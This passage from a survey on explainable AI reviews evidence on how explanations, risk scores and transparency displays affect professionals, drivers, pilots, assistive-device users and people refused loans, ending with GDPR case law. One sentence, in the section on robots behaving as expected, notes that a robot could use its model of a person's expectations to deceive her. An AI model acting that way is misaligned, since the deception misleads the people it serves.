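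Researchers can measure things in fraud detection that they often can't in medicine, because the correct answer usually emerges within weeks and every error costs money. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who reviewed purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approved low-risk purchases and rejected high-risk ones, so the analysts saw only those in between.

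The analysts first saw the details of each purchase, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. The explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a similar method for models built from decision trees.

The score alone made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues found the improvement was not statistically significant.

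Half of the purchases in the experiment were fraudulent and every mistake counted equally, both important differences from the analysts' normal work. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real fraud rate of 15%. They let analysts refer a purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work, and added explanations that listed random or plainly irrelevant inputs.

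They also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue. They estimated that blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 on average, because it may lose the sale and sometimes the customer. Letting through a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, including fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Their measure, percent dollar regret, divides the total cost of the analysts' errors by the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced.

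| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Dollar regret, 2022 | Seconds per decision, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With random inputs | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
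| With irrelevant inputs | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy by a significant 5.6 points but barely changed dollar regret. Analysts with the score blocked fewer legitimate purchases, but they caught almost the same share of frauds (49.3%, compared with 48.6% without it), and missed frauds cost more than blocked purchases.

Accuracy can be misleading here. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate purchases had the same average value, that person's regret would be (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13%, worse than in any condition. The multiplier of 4 is based on the assumption that a satisfied customer will later spend three times the value of the current purchase.

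LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition and the highest regret. The differences in regret between the explanations and the score alone could be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that LIME did harm, but it shows that accuracy and regret can rank the same decisions in opposite orders.

The explanations' clearest effect was to slow the analysts down. The score's main benefit was speed, mostly because analysts referred fewer purchases to a senior colleague. Referrals fell from 5.9% to 2.2%, and Amarasinghe and colleagues counted each one as ten extra minutes. The drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per decision.

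Analysts reported being sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score and 36% with LIME, but they didn't refer fewer purchases. They also rated the random and irrelevant explanations as poor, but this didn't change their decisions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues present their results as dramatically different from the earlier ones, partly because they describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues reported that it wasn't, so neither experiment showed a proven benefit from explanations over the score alone. The results differ more on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. That reversal can't be attributed to the new measure, because the fraud rate, the available choices and the number of purchases also changed. Each experiment had only three analysts, who worked through the conditions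 in a fixed order and had time to get used to the task.

In interviews afterwards, the analysts said the explanations had helped them decide where to look. They also wanted to know how the highlighted inputs related to past decisions and whether the information was accurate. They suggested rearranging the screen to put the most relevant details first, instead of adding a list to a page they already had to scan. Repetition may also have been a problem for people who review hundreds of purchases. In the first experiment, one input appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, so analysts could learn little from it about a particular purchase.

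*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) concludes from this work that designers should look for information that suits the task, whether or not it explains the model. It also describes a related experiment in which ordinary participants did a simplified version of choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Highlights from standard explanation methods made people more confident but did not improve their choices, and often worsened them. Highlighting similar passages in the two documents being compared led to better choices than showing the model's score alone. People can check these passages by reading them, which fits the argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

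### Child-welfare screening

Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide some of the best evidence that professionals can catch a system's errors without an explanation. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, workers have had a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. A model calculates the score from county records.

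For a time, a technical fault made the system miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had done. The workers had begun to take account of the scores after the county introduced them, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

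Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong. They could consult the family's records themselves, and they knew the caller's allegations, which the model did not use. A low score would look suspicious beside a detailed report of a recent injury. The study relied on records of past decisions, so it can't establish exactly how workers recognised the errors. An error that agreed with the other evidence would have been much harder to notice.

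Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed workers in the same county for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers compared the score with what they knew about the family and with their beliefs about the model's strengths and limits. Some of those beliefs were guesses, because the county had told them little about how the model worked. They also saw that the model predicted something different from what they had to decide. A worker wants to know whether a child is safe now, and a prediction about the next two years is only indirectly relevant to that.

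An explanation of individual scores might have helped these workers, but a description of what the model predicted and which records it used would have immediately replaced some of the guesswork. They would have needed this description only once, instead of during every call.

### What professionals ask about

In all these settings, professionals ask about the system's evidence and limits. The intensive care clinicians wanted trials and noticed that the system lacked a bedside examination, the fraud analysts wanted to know whether the highlighted information was accurate, and the caseworkers tried to identify what the score left out. Sivaraman and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Cai and colleagues, who found that medical practitioners needed to understand how a system was designed and validated overall before they could trust it in individual cases.

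The evidence that professionals want this information is fairly consistent, but it comes mostly from interviews with small groups. It doesn't show that they want this information more than an explanation of each output, because few researchers asked them to choose. The sepsis clinicians did find explanations useful, and one changed a treatment after seeing the model's scores for the alternatives.

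Evidence that the information would improve their decisions is weaker still. None of the experiments with professionals compared people who were told about the system's training data and blind spots with people who weren't. The closest is Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, in which telling crowdworkers how accurate the model was improved their decisions because they followed it more often. Following the model more often would do little to help a doctor spot the patients for whom it is wrong.

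General knowledge of a system's limits may also be difficult to apply. Sivaraman and colleagues observed that clinicians mostly kept the same trust or scepticism whatever kind of patient they were treating. The researchers suggest that developers and doctors validate recommendations separately for particular kinds of patient and introduce them in stages. A doctor would then see advice only for patients like those in the validation study, and would have less need to remember where the system fails.

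## What should a system show a pilot, a driver or a robot's user who must act within seconds?

A driver whose car suddenly brakes on a motorway has only seconds to respond, while a fraud analyst can spend a minute on a suspicious purchase. A recorded voice takes about four seconds to say a ten-word sentence, and in that time a car at 100 km/h travels more than 100 metres.

Sharing control differs from receiving advice. A doctor can take time to consider an aid's recommendation, but a car keeps moving while its driver works out what it is doing, and its actions combine with hers. The driver needs to know what the car is doing, what it will do next and when it is nearing the limits of what it can handle. The car's reasons are useful in the moment mainly when they help her predict one of these things.

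### Before, during and after

Designers can save most explanations for times when the user isn't busy. Papagni and Koeszegi (2022), in *Challenges and solutions for trustworthy explainable robots*, recommend that a robot first explain its role and what it can and can't do, because a new user lacks the experience to recognize when something is wrong. People want explanations again when a robot surprises them. In between, if the robot has proved reliable, explanations may be unnecessary or even harmful. When time is short, as in a rescue, people may want brief explanations that still include anything vital.

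For a car that steers and brakes under supervision, the three stages might look like this:

| When | What the driver needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | What the system can handle, and who is responsible for what | "Works only where lane markings are visible. You must watch the road." |
| While driving | The current action, the next one and any approaching limit | An arrow before a lane change; a sound and a vibration when she must steer |
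| Afterwards | The reason for anything surprising | "The car braked because it mistook a metal sign for an obstacle." |

A driver who read in January that the system needs visible lane markings may not think of it in June on a road where the markings are worn. So the car still has to warn her when she reaches one of the system's limits.

Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes a similar division for an unmanned vehicle that must escape a pursuer. Before the mission, an estimate of the chance of success helps the operator decide whether to approve the plan. During the mission, a signal that things aren't going as expected prompts her to reconsider.

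### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a machine can show its operator into three levels. The model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, draws on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a changing situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

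| Level | What the operator sees | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goal and proposed action | "Vehicle A will search the harbour." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Vehicle A is the fastest one with a suitable camera." |
| 3 | The predicted outcome, with its uncertainty | "Arrival in six minutes. Fog may slow it down." |

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one before, but an interface can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation the operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3). This makes sense because reasons take time to read, and an operator can often decide whether to intervene without them. But Bhaskara (2017) pointed out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* that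 nobody had tested this suggestion.

Leaving out the machine's reasons can also keep the operator from correcting it. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a hypothetical machine that plans around three constraints, one of which the operator knows to be unimportant. If she doesn't see the constraints, she can't tell the machine to ignore that one.

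Chen and colleagues expect transparency to lower an operator's trust when the display reveals that a machine is unreliable.

### Directing several unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles in a simulation. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

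Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, such as the speed and capabilities of each vehicle, and the third also showed what the agent was uncertain about. Bhaskara gives the results for the second and third displays and the improvement over the first, and the top row is calculated from these figures.

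| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Five of every eight recommendations were right, so these rates mean participants chose the better plan about 68%, 80% and 86% of the time. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time.

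Unlike the explanations in the used-car experiment, this information helped people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, most likely because participants who saw the agent's reasoning could notice when it had left out something they knew. The note about uncertainty made little difference to how often people accepted good recommendations, but it raised the rejection of bad ones by 14 percentage points.

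Neither workload nor response time increased. But the participants were comparing plans, not preventing a crash, and had time to read text and a chart. The information about the agent's reasoning was also always accurate, which an operator can't assume in practice.

### When more detail stops helping

Bhaskara reviewed five studies of this kind, including the one by Mercado and colleagues. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further and sometimes made it worse.

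In one of these studies, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent recommended route changes. Participants were less likely to accept bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead. When the agent also said how old the report was, the benefit disappeared. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* suggests that the extra detail was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog, for example, might mean that the road is still dangerous or that the fog has cleared.

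The same paper describes a study of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. People understood the robot's behaviour better and predicted it more accurately when the display included its projected outcomes. Showing the uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. But in a follow-up to the unmanned-vehicle experiment, people performed best when they saw the uncertainty, although they took longer to respond.

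Evidence from other settings is also mixed:

- **Ships.** Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency in autonomous collision avoidance affected operators' awareness and performance but not their mental workload.
- **A robot in a simulated city.** *The Effects of Agent Transparency on Human Interaction with an Autonomous Robotic Agent* (2015) reports better calibrated trust but no improvement in awareness.
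- **Identifying targets.** In a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classifications but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

On balance, transparency seems to help supervisors use automation more accurately, usually without much extra effort. This is weaker evidence about drivers and pilots, because a person can report a moderate workload over a whole mission and still have no attention to spare in the few seconds in which they must act. Bhaskara asked for experiments on whether time pressure removes the benefit.

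### What to tell a driver when the car brakes

Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, studied messages that drivers hear just before a car acts. They put 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking and compared three kinds of spoken message:

| Message | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How the car is acting | "The car is braking." | Poor driving |
| Why | "Obstacle ahead." | Better driving, and the message drivers preferred |
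| How and why | "The car is braking due to an obstacle ahead." | The safest driving, but more negative feelings |

The "why" message describes the road rather than the car's software, so a driver can look up, see the obstacle and steer accordingly. With "The car is braking", she learns only what she is about to feel anyway and still has to search for the cause. The combined message gives her both, but she has to take in more at a tense moment, which may be why people disliked it.

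The safest message was not the one drivers preferred, so a study that asked only about preferences would have missed it. Carmakers still can't ignore preferences, because drivers may turn off a message that annoys them. A short simulator session can't show whether the annoyance would fade after a month or lead people to switch the system off.

### Taking back control

Some cars drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when those conditions end. The driver may have been reading or looking at a phone. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) criticise early versions of Tesla's Autopilot for apparently relying on drivers to regain full alertness and override the system whenever it met something unforeseen.

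Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took a little under three seconds to respond to a request to take over. They responded faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual, and more slowly when they were holding a device. A driver may need considerably longer to drive well, because she can put her hands on the wheel before she knows what is in the next lane. United Nations rules for automated lane keeping normally give the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself.

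A takeover request works only if the car detects that the driver needs to take over. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that the driver must supervise. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, some involving cars that drove through red lights. Some drivers complained that they had no warning of what the car was about to do as it approached the light. These complaints are not findings, but they illustrate a problem that takeover requests can't solve, because a car that mistakes a red light for a green one won't detect that it needs help.

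The driver can catch a mistake like running a red light if she sees the car's next action early enough. At 50 km/h she needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming she takes one second to react and brakes hard. If a display shows her 40 metres before the light that the car is going to cross the junction, she has time to stop it. If she realises only at 20 metres, when the car still hasn't slowed, it is too late to stop before the light. She also has to be able to notice the display without taking her eyes off the road for long.

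### An automatic rescue for fighter pilots

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't responded, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The pilot may be disoriented or unconscious, so the system can't depend on the pilot's approval.

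Pilots see very little of this process. Two arrowheads appear on the pilot's display, move towards each other, and meet when the system takes over. They show a prediction of when the aircraft will act, but not why it will. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

An automatic pull-up at the wrong moment could disrupt a mission or endanger another aircraft, so the designers put avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. Pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Suppose they make 1,000 deliberate low passes for every one that would end in a crash. If the system intervened unnecessarily in 1% of the safe passes, there would be ten nuisance activations for every rescue, and many pilots would probably want to switch it off. Waiting until the last moment to intervene reduces these activations but leaves less time for a warning.

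Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) interviewed test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots' trust depended on whether the system avoided nuisance activations, whether it manoeuvred much as they would have, and whether training had demonstrated its reliability. Before any emergency, the pilots had already learned most of what they needed to understand about the system.

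Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) then interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots generally trusted the system, and reports of lives saved strengthened their trust, but they remained somewhat sceptical and tended to blame faults on hardware. The study also found, unexpectedly, that the arrowheads might change how pilots fly. A pilot could, for example, treat the gap between them as a measure of how much lower it is safe to go, a use that the designers of this simple display didn't intend.

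These interviews can't separate the effect of the display from that of training or the stories of rescued colleagues. But they show that people can trust a system that takes over completely, even if it gives them no reasons at the time. However, pilots train extensively, while most drivers never practise an automatic emergency manoeuvre.

### Motion that reveals its goal

A robot that shares a workspace with people can communicate through the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal, and legible if it helps her work out the goal early.

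A robot hand might start 40 cm in front of a table edge on which two cups stand 10 cm apart, one on each side of the centre. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, it is only 2.5 cm right of centre halfway there. An observer could easily think it was heading for the other cup.

Dragan and colleagues assume that people expect efficient motion, so a goal seems less likely if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it. In a simplified version of their formula, with both cups equally likely at the start,

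*P*(*G* | path) ∝ exp(−*d*)

where *d* is the extra distance in centimetres that the hand would travel if *G* were its goal. Halfway along the straight path, *d* is 0 for the right-hand cup and about 1.2 for the left-hand one. The observer should therefore put the probability of the right-hand cup at 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. If the hand had swung out to 8 cm right of centre by then, the probability would be 97%. The whole movement would be only about 1.5 cm longer.

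Legibility and predictability can conflict. Someone who already knows which cup the robot is reaching for may find its wide swing odd. Legibility matters most when a person has to infer the robot's goal, and predictability matters most when the person has chosen that goal.

### Behaving as expected or explaining the difference

Sreedharan and colleagues extend this idea from single movements to whole plans. A robot plans with its own model of the world, but the person watching has a different model of what the robot knows and can do. The robot's behaviour puzzles her when her model leads her to expect a different plan. The robot can then either behave as she expects or use what they call model reconciliation, which means giving her information that makes sense of its plan.

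Suppose a hospital robot usually takes a lift but today uses a ramp, which is three minutes slower. A nurse who thinks the lift is working would expect the robot to use it. The robot only needs to tell her that the lift is out of order, because that corrects the one belief that makes its plan look wrong. It doesn't need to show her its map or describe how it compares routes.

When the robot can either behave as people expect or explain why it doesn't, it can compare how much time each option takes. Suppose the route that nurses expect takes 10 seconds longer than the fastest one, and a nurse needs 15 seconds to read an explanation. For a single trip, taking the expected route adds less time. If she needs to read the explanation only once, explaining adds less time in total from the second trip onward. This comparison values the robot's time and the nurse's equally, which staff on a busy ward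 probably wouldn't. In an emergency, the nurse has so little attention to spare that the robot should usually behave as she expects.

A robot cannot always do what its user expects, or do it safely, for example when the expected route is blocked. Acting as expected can also conceal a problem. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot could use the same model of a person's expectations to deceive her.

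### Wheelchairs, robotic arms and artificial hands

People who use assistive devices to move have usually chosen the goal themselves. Someone steering a powered wheelchair towards a doorway needs to know how the chair will respond to her joystick, not to be told that it is going through the door. If the chair always slows at the same distance from the door frame, she can learn this and plan around it. An explanation after each swerve would hardly help her if the chair sometimes slowed and sometimes swerved.

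The chair's prediction of where she wants to go can still be wrong. For example, she may be approaching the doorway to speak to someone standing beside it when the chair starts to steer her through it. Resistance in the joystick could alert her as the steering begins, without her having to look at a screen, and she could push against it to regain control.

Users may want to keep control even when a system could save them effort. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) tested a robotic arm that inferred what people were reaching for and helped them get there. With more help, participants completed tasks faster and with less input, but they disagreed about whether they liked it, because they also wanted to keep control. These participants didn't depend on the arm in daily life. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim and colleagues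 (2012) studied people with spinal cord injuries and found that an automatic mode required less effort, but people who controlled the arm manually were more satisfied.

Part of the device's purpose is to give these users control. An evaluation that counts only speed and collisions would favour a wheelchair that takes over whenever it can steer better than its user. She might reasonably prefer one that leaves the steering to her, even if she sometimes scrapes a door frame. Designers could let her choose how much help she gets, and the right amount may change when she is tired.

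Artificial hands leave even less time for explanation. *Shared Human–Robot Proportional Control of a Dexterous Myoelectric Prosthesis* (Zhuang et al., 2019) describes a hand that combines the user's control of individual fingers with automatic grasping. The user's muscle signals move the fingers until they touch an object, and the hand then adjusts its grip. According to the researchers, it can react within 400 milliseconds if the object starts to slip, before the user is likely to notice. The user doesn't need to know why a finger tightened, but the hand must let go when she tries to open it.

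## What is owed to the people affected and to those who answer for the decision?

Doctors, drivers and wheelchair users act on a system's output themselves. People who are turned down by a bank or an employer usually never see the system, although its output may have determined the decision. They may want to understand the decision, challenge it or find out how to get a different one. If it wronged them, they may also want somebody to answer for it.

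These purposes are different from making good decisions. A bank's model could be more accurate than any loan officer and still leave an applicant with no way to correct a mistake in her file.

### What would have changed the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £40,000, without having to reveal how its model works.

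To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered application *x*′ that gets the desired result *y*′ and is as close as possible to the real application *x*. It minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered application, *d* is the distance between the two applications, and a larger λ makes reaching the desired result more important. Many different changes may work, so the choice of distance determines which one the applicant hears about.

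A bank might score applicants by taking their income in thousands of pounds, subtracting their card debt in thousands and adding two points for each year in their current job. It would approve anyone who scores at least 37. An applicant with an income of £40,000, a card debt of £10,000 and one year in her job would score 40 − 10 + 2 = 32, five points short.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. The last column uses assumed variations of £10,000 in income, £2,000 in debt and three years in a job.

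| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £45,000 | 37 | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 |
| Debt falls to £5,000 | 37 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 |
| Another 2.5 years in the same job | 37 | 2.5 ÷ 3 = 0.83 |

The program would select the higher income because it is the closest change. But the applicant might have £5,000 in savings and no prospect of a 12.5% pay rise. A distance calculated from other people's data doesn't show which change would be easier for her.

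### Whether the applicant can act on it

Recourse is a person's ability to get a different result by changing things within her control. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) presents a method for simple models that finds the easiest changes a person could make to get that result, excluding things she can't change, like age. For some people it can prove that no such change exists. A bank could run this check before using a model to learn how many of the applicants it refuses would have no way to qualify.

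Even a change within the applicant's control can have side effects. If she moves to a new job that pays £45,000, her time in the job goes back to zero and her score is 45 − 10 + 0 = 35. The bank refuses her again, although what it told her about its model was true. She would need to earn £47,000 in a new job to be accepted. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the actions recommended to people should take account of such effects. To recommend such actions, the bank has to know how one circumstance affects another, and its model may not include that information.

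The model may also change before she reapplies. Suppose her employer raises her pay to £45,000 after six months, but the bank has raised the pass mark to 40. She now scores 45 − 10 + 3 = 38. The bank could promise to honour its original statement for a year, but it would then lend to some people it now considers too risky. It could instead give her a higher target that allows for later changes, but that target might be higher than she turns out to need. The bank could at least prevent a misunderstanding by dating its statement and saying clearly whether it is a promise.

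### Whether she can contest it

A counterfactual that helps an applicant qualify next time may not help her appeal the decision, as the example of Anne's transposed digits showed. If this applicant really owes £1,000 and someone typed an extra zero, her correct score is 40 − 1 + 2 = 41 and the bank should have approved the loan. She can't discover the error without seeing the debt figure the bank used.

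If the bank gives her only a list of influential features, such as "income, card debt and time in current job", she can't spot the extra zero because the list doesn't include the figures the bank used. She also can't tell how much would have to change. She may also object to the rule itself, for example because it penalises people who have recently returned to work after caring for a child. The bank would then have to defend the rule, which it can't do by citing a feature's weight in the model.

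*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) describes three reasons why a patient might question a diagnosis made with AI advice. She may want to know how certain the diagnosis is before making a serious decision, may have expected a different one, or may suspect that something went wrong. A patient who expected another disease needs to know why the evidence counts against it. One who suspects commercial influence needs to know who developed the system and what they stand to gain.

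Ploug and Holm conclude that explanation methods will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result. They overstate their case when they claim that most of these methods describe only the model in general, because LIME and heatmaps can describe a single output. But even a description of a single output can fail to answer the patient's question. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient who learns that a certain test is important to the model and knows that she never had it. This gives her a reason to object, but to pursue the objection she needs her own record and someone with the authority to review the diagnosis. They suggest that in some cases she may also need a right to a second opinion.

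### Why the person deciding may need reasons

In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) consider what someone needs to be properly responsible for a decision made with a machine's advice. In their example, a biased hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, too low for a management job. If the system rejected her automatically, there might be nobody she could fairly blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

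They give two reasons for closing the gap. First, a person who expects to be blamed for discrimination has an incentive to be careful. Second, April should be able to demand an apology from someone because the system that harmed her, unlike a natural disaster, was built and operated by people.

The developers may not be the right people to blame. Many people may have contributed to the system, none of whom could have foreseen this result. They may even have built the least biased system possible, which still treats a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues therefore want a person to make the final decision in many high-stakes cases. They allow exceptions, such as self-driving cars that must react before a person could take over.

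In April's case, this person is Herbert, a human resources manager. His presence alone doesn't close the gap, because people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes a neighbour, they are responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert reasonably trusts an accredited system, he knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her.

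An explanation could help him find out. If it listed April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system had rated similar applicants.

Baum and colleagues also argue that, without explanations, the system's advice is either pointless or undermines Herbert's responsibility. If he and the system agree, its advice makes no difference. Suppose instead that Herbert puts April among his top three candidates because of her experience, her grades from Yale and a foreign language, but the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice between the two judgments is arbitrary.

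This dilemma is too strict. Agreement could reasonably make Herbert more confident, and in a disagreement he could ask April about her plans or consider whether he or the system has the better record and follow that one. Baum and colleagues accept the point about records, but note that the two records can be equally good and that it is hard to find out whether a company hired the best applicant. Their argument works best for disagreements that Herbert has no other way to resolve.

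For these they recommend a "reason explanation", which tells Herbert which facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how strongly. It also has to show when one fact cancels another. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives April no credit for her degree and also counts the bribe against her. Herbert agrees about the degree but, being unscrupulous, thinks a rich and well-connected family would be useful to the company.

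He might learn from a counterfactual that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed the university. But he can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April or did both, so he can't identify which part of the system's reasoning he disagrees with.

Reason explanations are still mostly a proposal. Baum and colleagues suggest deriving them from a simpler model that imitates the original, as LIME does. If the simpler model left out April's postcode, Herbert would know no more about the discrimination than before, but he would appear to have known the system's reasons. An explanation that serves as grounds for blaming someone therefore has to be faithful to the original model.

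### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, even though the operators shared control with machines that other people had designed.

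Explanations could make this worse. After April complains, the company could point out that her postcode was on Herbert's screen and he should have noticed. But if a proper comparison with similar applicants takes 20 minutes and the company allows him five minutes per application, he can check at most a quarter of them. Knowing the system's reasons doesn't give him the time to investigate them or the authority to reject its advice.

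In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies make faulty systems seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility onto front-line staff. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

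The experiment with clinicians and a deliberately biased model supports this worry, because explanations that exposed the bias restored little or none of the lost accuracy. By Baum and colleagues' standard, many of those clinicians were arguably in a position to know that something was wrong. It would still be harsh to blame one of them for a mistake that trained professionals commonly make under those conditions.

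Oversight can work, however. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow the risk score when it was wrong. They had their own information about each family and could override the score.

Baum and colleagues are right that Herbert can't fairly take the blame for discrimination he had no way to recognise. But giving him the system's reasons is not enough to make blame fair if competent people with his time and authority don't usually catch such errors. In that case, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the system and set his workload. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they accept that companies may share responsibility when they could have done more to prevent harm.

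### When a score is a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right applies at least to decisions under Article 22, which are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Even then there must be safeguards, which in cases of contract or consent include the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

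Read narrowly, this would exclude most decision aids, because a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected a narrow reading in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it claimed trade secrecy for the factors and their weights. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

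The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the result, because the credit agency could say that it hadn't made the decision and the lender usually wouldn't have the information.

So a company can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve each result. But the ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU set no percentage above which a score counts as a decision. A doctor who examines the patient and often overrides the biopsy aid is probably making her own decision. If she always followed the aid, the patient would have a better argument that the decision was automated.

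### What the company has to explain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. Another court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the company must provide.

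According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a company that automates credit assessments must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to challenge the decision. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

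The CJEU added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The court presented this counterfactual as one suitable method but did not make it compulsory. The ruling doesn't require the change to be one she can make, or the company to approve her if she makes it, so the counterfactual doesn't amount to recourse.

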